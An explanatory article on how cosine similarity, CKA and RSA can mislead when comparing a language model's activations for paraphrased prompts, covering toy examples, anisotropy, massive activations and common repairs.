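# Pitfalls of cosine, CKA and RSA similarity when comparing language model activations

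## What cosine, CKA and RSA measure when two wordings are compared

Cosine similarity, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) measure how similar the internal states of neural networks are. Cosine similarity comes from basic geometry, RSA was introduced in neuroscience in 2008, and researchers began using CKA to study neural networks in 2019. All three are now applied to language models, in part to test whether a model reaches the same or a similar internal state when it receives one question in two different wordings. If it does, the paraphrases are said to converge. The three scores can differ widely, and on some data one is near its maximum while another is zero. Which score to rely on depends on the properties of the internal states that each one captures or ignores.

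### From a prompt to a vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The question "What is the highest mountain in France?" comes to about eight tokens, and the rewording "In France, which mountain is the highest?" comes to about nine. After each layer, the model has one vector for every token, typically a few thousand numbers long. This vector is the token's activation at that layer, which many papers call a "hidden state". A model with 32 layers therefore produces about 256 activations for the first wording and about 288 for the second. These activations have no built-in pairing across the two wordings, so a researcher has to choose which ones to compare.

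Most current language models are causal, meaning that a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the second wording, the activation for "France" can reflect only the words "In France", because the question comes later. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) makes the usual point that only the last token's activation can depend on the whole input, which is a reason to read the model there. The common alternative, mean pooling, averages the activations of all tokens into one vector, including many that reflect only the opening of the prompt.

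Using the last token also has drawbacks. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that training shapes its activation to predict the next token, not to summarise a sentence. *Causal2Vec* (2025) describes a recency bias towards words near the end of the text, which in the mountain question would be "France" in one wording and "highest" in the other. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) argues that squeezing a long text into a single position creates a bottleneck, which averaging over all tokens relieves. Some researchers use activations from the model's reply instead of the prompt. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), for example, compares the activation of the last generated token with the mean over all generated tokens.

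How much the choice of pooling rule matters depends on the use. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 rules for turning token activations into one vector, using three models of seven to nine billion parameters and passages that were mostly 300–500 tokens long. A linear classifier had to distinguish passages with some property, such as an academic tone, from passages without it. Agarwal scored each rule by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random passage with the property above a random one without it (0.5 is chance). Averaged over 17 properties, the last token scored 0.764 and the best rule 0.780, with mean pooling close to the best. On the six properties of moderate difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports smaller differences for sentiment, where mean pooling beat the last token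 by 0.006 to 0.015 in three models. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither experiment tested paraphrases. A classifier also learns which coordinates to disregard, whereas cosine similarity uses them all, so small differences between pooling rules in classification don't guarantee small differences in cosine similarity.

Comparing activations also requires choosing a layer. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* cites earlier work on 32 embedding tasks in which intermediate layers often did better than the final one. Reports of similarity scores should therefore state the layer and the reading rule.

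### Cosine similarity

Once each prompt has become a single vector, cosine similarity compares two of them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change the cosine, because the vector's length cancels, and neither does rotating both vectors together. Adding the same vector to both can change it. This matters a great deal because the activations of unrelated prompts tend to share a large common component, which makes them point in similar directions (anisotropy).

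Cosine similarity can be computed from a single paraphrase pair. For a set of questions, researchers usually compute it for each paraphrase pair and report the average, which doesn't measure how the questions relate to one another.

### Linear CKA

CKA uses the activations for all the questions together. Let X be a table in which each row is the activation for one question under the first wording, and let Y be the corresponding table for the second wording, with the questions in the same order. The computation has three steps.

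Centering comes first: from every column of X, subtract that column's average over all n questions, and do the same in Y. Next, take the dot product of every row of X with every other row and with itself. This gives an n-by-n table K = XXᵀ of how similar each question is to each other question under the first wording, and Y gives a corresponding table L = YYᵀ. Finally, compare the two tables entry by entry:

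CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is a cosine again, but between two tables of similarities and no longer between two activations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who brought the score to neural networks, show that for the linear version it equals

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars around a matrix stand for the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It has no meaning for one paraphrase pair: with a single question centering leaves only zeros, and with two questions the score is always 1, provided the two activations differ under each wording.

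An older measure of alignment between similarity tables did not include the centering step. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, added it because the uncentered measure did not correlate well with the prediction accuracy of the corresponding kernels (functions that measure the similarity of two items).

Shifting, uniformly scaling or rotating the activations does not change centered linear CKA, as Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*. Centering removes any vector added to all rows, the denominator cancels any uniform scaling, and a rotation R drops out of the similarity table because (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The score stays the same even if the two wordings' activations are shifted, scaled and rotated differently.

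CKA changes when some directions in the activations are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately, although a score should arguably ignore multiplication by an invertible matrix, since the next layer can multiply by the inverse and leave the network's output unchanged. They gave two reasons. First, when vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are items, any score that ignores invertible matrices gives the same result for every full-rank set of activations. This would happen with a few hundred prompts in a model with a few thousand coordinates per activation. Second, and more fundamentally, networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large directions of variation, so the relative size of directions carries information that a score should keep. Keeping it means that large directions count for more than small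 ones, and a few extreme items can decide the result.

Implementations of CKA also vary more than its formula suggests. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) examined five public code repositories and needed 12 names to distinguish the versions they found. The versions differ in how they measure similarity between items, how they correct for a limited sample, and whether they transform the final score. One version takes the arccosine of the score, so a perfect match comes out as 0. Scores for the same pair of datasets varied widely across versions.

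### RSA

RSA, which comes from neuroscience, also compares relations among items. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, but nobody could tell which unit of a model should correspond to which recorded cell or patch of tissue. RSA avoids this problem by measuring the distances between items within each system. The resulting distance tables have the same rows and columns whatever the systems consist of, so a researcher can correlate them (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013, *Representational geometry*).

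For two wordings the procedure is this. Compute the distance d between the activations of every two questions under the first wording, do the same under the second, and correlate the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = corr( d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(yᵢ, yⱼ) ), over all pairs of questions i < j

With n questions, each list has n(n − 1)/2 distances. The usual correlations give a score between −1 and 1. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) names correlation distance, Euclidean distance and Mahalanobis distance (Euclidean distance after a transformation that evens out the noise) as the popular choices for d. It recommends comparing the lists with a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs by distance and does not assume that the distances in one list grow in proportion to those in the other.

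The choice of distance d determines which changes to the activations leave an RSA score unchanged. The results below are for three common distances, with either an ordinary or a rank correlation to compare the lists.

| Distance between two items | Changes that leave the score alone | Changes that can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | rotation; a common shift; uniform scaling | rescaling items by different factors; stretching some directions |
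| Cosine distance (1 − cosine) | rotation; rescaling each item by its own positive factor | a common shift; stretching some directions |
| Correlation distance (1 − Pearson correlation across coordinates) | rescaling each item by its own positive factor; adding one number to all coordinates of an item | most rotations; most common shifts; stretching some directions |

Sources differ on the last row. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists Pearson correlation among the functions that rotations and shifts leave unchanged, but lists the original form of RSA, which uses that correlation, as sensitive to rotation. This form of RSA is sensitive in general, because Pearson correlation subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates, and most rotations and shifts alter this average differently for different items.

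RSA and CKA are closely related. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) proved that linear CKA equals RSA with squared Euclidean distances when both distance tables are centered and compared by cosine. Most implementations of RSA omit the centering. Williams gives an example of three items in two dimensions where CKA is 0 but RSA by uncentered cosine is about 1/3, and shows that this is the lowest uncentered score three such points can have. He leaves open whether centering is always desirable in RSA. An RSA score of 0.3 may therefore be about the lowest possible without centering, but a sign of modest similarity with it.

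### Four questions with two coordinates each

A small invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, and a researcher records activations for four questions, each in two wordings. Wording A has the form "What is the highest mountain in France?" and wording B has the form "In France, which mountain is the highest?"

| Question | Wording A | Wording B |
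|---|---|---|
| highest mountain in France | (100, 1) | (100, 1) |
| highest mountain in Japan | (100, −1) | (100, 1) |
| longest river in France | (100, 1) | (100, −1) |
| longest river in Japan | (100, −1) | (100, −1) |

The first coordinate is always 100. The second depends on the country in wording A and on whether the question is about a mountain or a river in wording B. A strong recency bias could produce something like this, since A ends with the country and B ends with "highest" or "longest".

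Any two of these vectors have a cosine of at least 0.9998. The lowest value, (10,000 − 1)/(10,000 + 1), is between (100, 1) and (100, −1). The average over the four paraphrase pairs is 0.9999, which would look like nearly perfect convergence if reported alone.

CKA is exactly 0. Centering removes the 100 and leaves the second coordinates, which are 1, −1, 1, −1 in A and 1, 1, −1, −1 in B. Their item-by-item products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to zero. The numerator of CKA is the square of that sum here, so it is also zero. Without centering, the same formula would return about 0.99999999, for the same reason that the cosines are so high.

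The RSA result is −0.5, 0.5 or 0, depending on which distances are used and how they are compared. The Euclidean distances for the six pairs of questions are 2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 2 in wording A and 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 in wording B. Their correlation is −0.5, whether one uses the values or the ranks. The uncentered cosine between the squared distances is 0.5. If the tables of squared distances are centered first, the cosine is 0, which matches CKA, as Williams's theorem requires.

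Replacing 100 with −100 in wording A gives each question a new activation whose cosine with the original is −0.9998, close to the lowest possible value. CKA and Euclidean RSA between the new and original sets are both 1, because the sets differ by a common shift. Someone using only cosine would conclude that the two sets have nothing in common, while someone using only CKA would conclude that they are identical, even though both computed their scores correctly.

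### Three meanings of convergence

"Paraphrases converge" can refer to three different claims, and a researcher may establish one without the others.

One claim is that the activations of two prompts with the same meaning lie closer together than those of two prompts with different meanings. Cosine similarity, like any other distance between single activations, is evidence about this claim only when matched pairs are compared with mismatched ones, because the level of the cosine alone doesn't settle it. For the four questions, the matched pairs across wordings A and B average 0.9999, but so do the twelve mismatched pairs, such as the French mountain in wording A with the Japanese river in wording B. Prompts with the same meaning are therefore no closer together than prompts with different meanings, despite the high cosines. In the version with −100, the matched pairs average −0.9998 and the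 mismatched pairs −0.9999, so the matched pairs are very slightly closer, even though their cosines are near the minimum of −1.

Another claim is that the questions have the same relations to one another under both wordings. For example, if the two French questions are neighbours in one wording, they are neighbours in the other. CKA and RSA can confirm this even when the activations for the two wordings lie far apart, because shifting or rotating one whole set does not change the relations inside it. For the same reason, a high score does not show that prompts lie near their paraphrases. CKA can be 1 even if every prompt lies nearer to some unrelated prompt in the other wording than to its own paraphrase.

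The remaining claim is that later layers treat the two states alike, so that the model computes the same thing from both. This is often the claim of interest, and none of the three scores measures it. If we flip the sign of the second coordinate of wording A for every question, matched items have a cosine of 0.9998 with the originals, and both CKA and Euclidean RSA are 1, because a reflection preserves all distances. But if a unit in the next layer shifts the answer towards France when the second coordinate is positive and towards Japan when it is negative, the model would name the wrong country for all four questions.

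CKA and RSA are unaffected by rotations of the activations. This suits the comparisons they were designed for, between two separately trained networks or between a brain and a network, because the two systems share no coordinates and each has its own later stages of processing. When two wordings are compared at one layer of one model, the coordinates already correspond and the same later weights act on both sets of activations. A rotation that leaves the CKA score unchanged may therefore still affect what the model computes next.

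The scores can also fall even when the model uses the activations in the same way. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving some of the items far in one direction can sharply lower linear CKA without changing the output of a next layer whose weights are orthogonal to that direction. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that there are pairs of representations computing the same function whose linear CKA tends to zero. These proofs don't establish how often this happens with paraphrases in a trained language model, but they do show that a low score alone is not enough to infer that the model uses two wordings differently.

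In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity, which concerns activations, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. They also conclude that the two should not generally be expected to correlate. However, when outputs differ, activations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes entirely from the final output layer. Two wordings given to the same model pass through the same output layer, so if their outputs differ, their activations must too. That difference may still be so small relative to the rest of the activation that cosine similarity barely reflects it.

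Testing the claim about use requires an intervention such as activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves some of its activations, then runs it on another prompt with the saved activations replacing those at chosen places, and observes how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

Patching can also help decide which token and layer to compare. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applied it to pairs of active and passive sentences, where the model had to supply the subject of the first sentence at the end of the second. In early layers the patch worked when it replaced the activation at the subject, and in late layers it worked when it replaced the activation at the final token. If the mountain questions behave the same way, a similarity score taken at the last token in an early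 layer compares the activations at two question marks, where the model has not yet moved much information about France.

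## How a shared mean and a few large coordinates inflate cosine similarity

In the four-question example, one coordinate fixed at 100 pushed every cosine above 0.999. Trained language models also have such coordinates, and in some layers a single one accounts for nearly all of the cosine similarity between unrelated words.

### Anisotropy

If activations pointed in all directions equally often, two unrelated ones would have a cosine similarity of 0 on average. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) averaged the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different sentences at each layer of the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. This average is now a common measure of anisotropy, which is how unevenly activations are spread across directions. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in layer 12, the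 last.

The meaning of a cosine score depends on the average cosine between unrelated words. Suppose the activations of one word in many different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. The model hardly adjusts the word to its context if unrelated words average 0, but if they average 0.99, the occurrences of this one word are less alike than words picked at random. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-word average from every score for that layer.

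The average cosine similarity between two independently drawn activations depends only on m, the mean of the activations after each is scaled to length 1. It is exactly m · m, the squared length of m. This average is zero whenever the scaled vectors cancel out, which can happen even if they all lie close to a single line, with half pointing each way. Some coordinates may therefore have almost no effect on the score even when the average is zero.

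To find out which coordinates do, one can split the cosine into a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Averaged over random pairs, each term gives that coordinate's contribution to the anisotropy.

### One large coordinate among thousands

Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates that vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, plus one more that is always 200. Its squared length is about 4,096 + 200² = 44,096. For two unrelated prompts the products of the ordinary coordinates roughly cancel, and the large coordinate contributes 40,000:

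cos ≈ 40,000 / 44,096 ≈ 0.91

Now take a paraphrase pair whose ordinary coordinates correlate at 0.8. They add 0.8 × 4,096 ≈ 3,277 to the numerator:

cos ≈ 43,277 / 44,096 ≈ 0.98

A correlation of r in the ordinary coordinates gives a cosine of about 0.907 + 0.093r, so correlations from 0 to 1 all produce cosines between about 0.907 and 1. Subtracting the baseline, as Ethayarajh did, leaves 0.074 for the paraphrase pair, which looks like almost no similarity. Centering works better. It removes the mean activation, which is 200 in the large coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and the cosines become 0.8 for the paraphrase pair and 0 for the other pair.

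Even without centering, the pairs stay in the same order here because every pair gets the same addition. Chance changes the cosines of unrelated pairs by only about 0.002, so 0.98 is clearly different from 0.91, and anyone who also scored control pairs would reach the right conclusion.

That stops being true once the large coordinate varies. Suppose it is +200 when a prompt ends in a question mark and −200 when it ends in a full stop, with half of the prompts of each kind. "What is the highest mountain in France?" and "Name the highest mountain in France." then have opposite signs in that coordinate. Their ordinary coordinates still correlate at 0.8, but their cosine is (−40,000 + 3,277) / 44,096, or about −0.83, while two unrelated questions have a cosine of 0.91, so cosine depends mainly on punctuation. Yet the average cosine over all unrelated pairs is 0, since half agree in sign and half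 do not, so this layer has no anisotropy by Ethayarajh's measure. Centering on the mean of all prompts doesn't help, because the mean of the large coordinate is already 0.

### Rogue dimensions in four early models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) coined the term "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite*. They ran Wikipedia text through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 coordinates and 12 layers, and drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens. For each layer, they computed each coordinate's share of the average cosine. They then deleted the coordinates with the largest shares, recomputed all the cosines, and squared the correlation between the old and new values. A result near 1 means the deleted coordinates hardly affected which pairs looked similar, while a result near 0 means the original cosines carried almost no information about the remaining coordinates.

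| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variance explained after deleting one | After deleting three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |

The lowest figure was 0.028, for XLNet's layer 12 after deleting one of 768 coordinates. The average cosine and the ranking of similarities can have different causes. In GPT-2, the top coordinate supplies three quarters of the average cosine, but deleting it changes the pattern of similarities only moderately. Deleting the next two as well destroys most of the pattern, although they contribute far less to the average. The problem also grows with depth. Before the first layer, deleting one coordinate left the figure at 0.999 in three of the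 models and 0.81 in RoBERTa.

The example with the question mark and the full stop exaggerates a real pattern. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the values of these coordinates depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop and whether it came first in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56, respectively, for tokens elsewhere.

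They also tested whether these coordinates affect the models' predictions as much as they affect cosine. In each of the last four layers, they set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured the KL divergence between the original and the new word probabilities over 10,000 predictions. KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

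Finally, they compared cosines with human ratings for 4,577 pairs of words, averaging each word's activations over a few hundred sentences. Standardizing the activations first (subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) improved the agreement in every layer except BERT's early ones. Late layers, which earlier work had described as poor at representing word meaning, then did about as well as the middle layers or better. The late layers' activations already contained this information before standardization, but a few coordinates dominated the cosine and obscured it.

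### Massive activations in current models

All four of those models date from 2018 or 2019. In newer models, the most extreme values are larger and occur at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the largest value in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, such values appear in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of". Large values that recur across many tokens are a separate phenomenon. By a standard criterion, LLaMA2-7B has ten coordinates with such recurring values, and these do not include either of the two with massive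 activations.

In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the last-token activation for "Name the highest mountain in France." should point almost entirely along two coordinates, because that token is the first full stop in the text. This should not happen for the version that ends with a question mark. The last-token activations of any two short prompts that end in their only full stop would therefore have a cosine similarity close to 1, regardless of the prompts' content.

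Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. In the early layers this turns its activation towards one particular direction, s.
2. An early feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, has a few output coordinates that are roughly λ(s · h)², where h is the normalized activation and λ is very large. An activation aligned with s gets enormous values there. For nearly all other tokens, s · h is close to zero.
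3. Each later block adds its output to the running total, so the large values persist through the middle of the network.
4. One or a few blocks near the end add values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancels them.

Full stops and newlines develop massive activations in the same way, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves. The identity of the first token hardly matters, since in seven Llama and Qwen models at least 98% of vocabulary items produced a massive activation when placed first.

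The change happens abruptly, in the second of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B and the seventh of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also place it in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, and show that from there on the first token's activation points in nearly the same direction for every input. In these layers, the cosine between the first tokens of any two prompts is therefore close to 1. Mean pooling includes this nearly constant activation in the prompt's average, with a weight that depends on the prompt's length. The same few large values can also dominate a CKA score.

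Design choices strongly affect the size of these large coordinates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sink ratio measures how widely attention heads concentrate on a token such as the first, regardless of the text.

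| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (normalization before each block) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A squashing function applied to each coordinate instead of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Standard, with an input-dependent gate on each attention head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |

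Training settings also matter. Without weight decay, which penalizes large weights, the standard design reached 12,275. A researcher has to check each model to know whether it has massive activations.

Whether a model appears to have massive activations can also depend on which token positions are measured. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) report maximum values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. But they recorded activations at chosen words in a sentence, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found massive activations at the first token of Llama 3 8B. The two models probably differ because Llama puts a special start token before the text, so a sentence's first word is never in first position, whereas Qwen has no such token. Llama 3 may well be unproblematic for last-token comparisons, but massive activations would still affect an average that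 includes the start token.

Massive activations give an attention head somewhere to put its weight when no token is relevant. A head's weights over the tokens available to it must add up to 1, so it can't give all of them zero weight. Before each attention block, normalization divides an activation by its length (and multiplies by a constant). When a few coordinates are huge, this division leaves the others close to zero, so all tokens with massive activations end up with nearly the same vector. A head can learn to attend to that vector by default, which makes the token an "attention sink". The table shows that models can also form attention sinks without massive activations, and that an explicit gate makes most sinks unnecessary.

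Removing massive activations from a model trained with them can greatly reduce its accuracy. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut mean accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, while setting the same four to their average values left it at 69%. Accuracy therefore depends on these values being large, but hardly on their small variations from one text to another. This is compatible with the harmless deletions in GPT-2 and XLNet, because Timkey and van Schijndel deleted coordinates in the last four layers, while Sun, Chen and colleagues intervened where the values first appear, with nearly all of the network still to come.

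### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue that the transformer architecture itself causes anisotropy. A more common explanation is that the training objective causes it, because predicting words, most of which are rare, pushes their vectors in a common direction. But they also found anisotropy in language models whose objectives should not have this effect, and in transformers trained on other kinds of data. Their earlier paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), examined untrained transformer layers and models that read characters instead of words. It suggests that self-attention needs anisotropy to produce sharply focused attention patterns.

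*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) shows that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, which result from adjustments to the final normalization layer during training. This refutes the claim that every transformer must become anisotropic, but it doesn't make cosine comparisons safe at every layer of Pythia. Li and Subramani found that a very small number of directions accounts for almost all the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B, as in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, and they link this collapse to coordinates with unusually large values.

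Researchers still disagree about whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) follows EuroBERT, Pythia and SmolLM2 through their training checkpoints and treats anisotropy as inherent and as a serious obstacle to interpreting the geometry. Part of the disagreement is about what "anisotropy" means. If a few coordinates produce most of the average cosine, as in the four models studied in 2021, then anisotropy is not a property of the whole space. Where massive activations are the cause, the experiments with normalization and gating show that a transformer can do without them without increasing perplexity.

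For comparing prompts, the average cosine at the layer in question matters more than what causes it. Whether that average is high depends on the baseline. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* compares the averages in real models with those of random vectors that favour no direction. The cosine that only one random pair in twenty exceeds is about 0.4 in 16 dimensions, but below 0.03 in 4,096. Even an average of 0.1 is therefore far above what chance would produce in a model of ordinary width.

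### Repairs and what they cost

The usual repairs give different results on the example with the question mark and the full stop. The table shows the cosine, or the rank correlation, for two unrelated questions and for two paraphrases that end in different punctuation. A good repair should give about 0 for the unrelated questions and about 0.8 for the paraphrases.

| Repair | Unrelated, same punctuation | Paraphrases, different punctuation |
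|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | −0.83 |
| Subtract the mean of all prompts | 0.91 | −0.83 |
| Subtract a separate mean for each kind of ending | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Standardize every coordinate | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Remove the direction of greatest variance | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Correlate the ranks of the coordinates | 0.00 | 0.79 |

**Centering** is the mildest correction and is enough when the large coordinate is nearly constant. In the human-rating test, it helped most of the models but not the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary strongly. The result depends on which mean is subtracted. If every prompt in wording A ends with a question mark and every prompt in wording B with a full stop, subtracting a separate mean for each wording removes the effect of the punctuation. It also removes every other constant difference between the wordings, including any that changes the model's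 answers. Subtracting one shared mean from both wordings preserves these differences.

The mean activation also depends on the kind of text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2, the mean on one sample of prose had a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 with the mean on other prose, but only 0.76 to 0.84 with the mean on code (Tuomi, 2026, *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*). A mean taken from Wikipedia may therefore be a poor match for a set of programming questions.

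Tuomi's main result is that the shared mean affects the model's computation. It acts as a reference level that keeps most units in the feed-forward blocks switched off. He left out the first 16 tokens of each text, so this effect is separate from the massive activations at the start. Deleting each activation's component along the mean direction at layer 6 changed the predicted probabilities by a KL divergence of 1.43, against 0.02 for an equally large change in a random direction. Deleting the mean component at layer 14 gave a divergence of 0.27.

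Activations can still be centered for a comparison, since subtracting a constant from saved copies doesn't change the model and preserves differences between prompts along the mean direction. But those differences may deserve extra weight. Tuomi found that noise along the mean direction did 8 to 42 times as much damage as equally strong noise in a random direction, and centered cosine gives both directions equal weight.

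Standardizing was the most reliable fix in the 2021 experiment, and it handles coordinates that vary widely as well as those that are consistently large. But it also gives coordinates with almost no variation as much weight as any other. Suppose two paraphrases correlate at 0.8 in 1,000 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 3,096 coordinates contain only independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their cosine is 800 / 1,031, or about 0.78. After standardizing, it is 800 / 4,096, or about 0.20. A low standardized cosine may therefore reflect amplified noise, so researchers who report one should also give the raw and centered values.

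**Removing the top directions** means centering the activations and then deleting the directions along which they vary most. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted seven, following a rule of thumb of one per hundred coordinates. This generally worked, but it did little for the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Deleting only one direction worked better in RoBERTa, while no number they tried helped much in GPT-2's last layer. A researcher can therefore tune the number until the result looks right. The method also discards any other information the deleted directions carry. For example, a direction that separates question marks from full stops matters if the model answers questions but merely continues statements.

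Shi and colleagues found that the effect of removing coordinates depends heavily on which ones are removed, though they edited the model itself rather than a similarity calculation. In Qwen3-4B, they blanked some of the first token's coordinates before each attention block, starting from the layer where massive activations emerge. Blanking the 10% of coordinates with the largest normalization weights raised the average score over five benchmarks slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9, while blanking all the coordinates lowered it to 37.9. Choosing coordinates by the size of their activations instead hurt performance substantially.

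**Rank correlation** replaces each value with its rank among the coordinates of the same activation, so a value of 200 counts no more than any other top value. It is the only one of these repairs that works on a single pair of prompts, because it needs no reference sample. It improved agreement with human ratings in every layer of all four models, though often by less than standardizing did. However, it doesn't remove a shared mean spread over many coordinates, so unrelated prompts will still correlate if the same few hundred coordinates rank high in every activation. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared nineteen similarity measures and treats anisotropy as the deciding factor between cosine and rank-based measures.

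Another option is to recalibrate the scores without changing the activations. Tacheny (2026), in *Calibrated Similarity For Reliable Geometric Analysis Of Embedding Spaces*, reports that raw cosines in pretrained embedding spaces rank pairs much as people do but fall in a narrow, high range. Tacheny corrects this by fitting a nondecreasing curve that maps cosines to human similarity ratings. Such a curve can spread out the scores between 0.91 and 0.98, but it never reverses their order, so it can't fix a ranking that punctuation has reversed.

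### The same function in different coordinates

Standardizing also raises the question of which scale is right. If we divide the coordinate that is always 200 by 200 and multiply every weight applied to it by 200, the next layer's weighted inputs stay exactly the same, but the cosine between two unrelated prompts falls from 0.91 to about 0.0002.

More generally, let h be an activation that the next layer multiplies by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix D, replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹. The product is unchanged, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. The cosine between two activations u and v becomes

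cos_D(u, v) = uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv), with G = DᵀD

This equals the original cosine for all pairs only if D is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied cosine similarity in recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. One common training method penalizes only the size of the combined predictions. The solution is then equally good if any coordinate of the user vectors is stretched and the same coordinate of the item vectors is shrunk by the same factor. In the full-rank version of the model, one choice of scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0, and another gives quite different cosines, even though the predictions are identical. A second training method penalizes the user and item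 vectors separately, which fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best guide to meaning.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in small image classifiers by transforming the hidden activations and adjusting the weights to compensate. For handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same, but cosines between images changed by 0.13 on average, and each image lost between one and two of its ten nearest neighbours. In a network for colour photographs, the average change was 0.05. A stronger transformation, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, gave 37% of the images a new nearest neighbour.

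Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and it magnifies noise more than standardizing does. In the digits network, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. Cain also recommends CKA as more stable under such changes, although unequal stretching alters CKA too.

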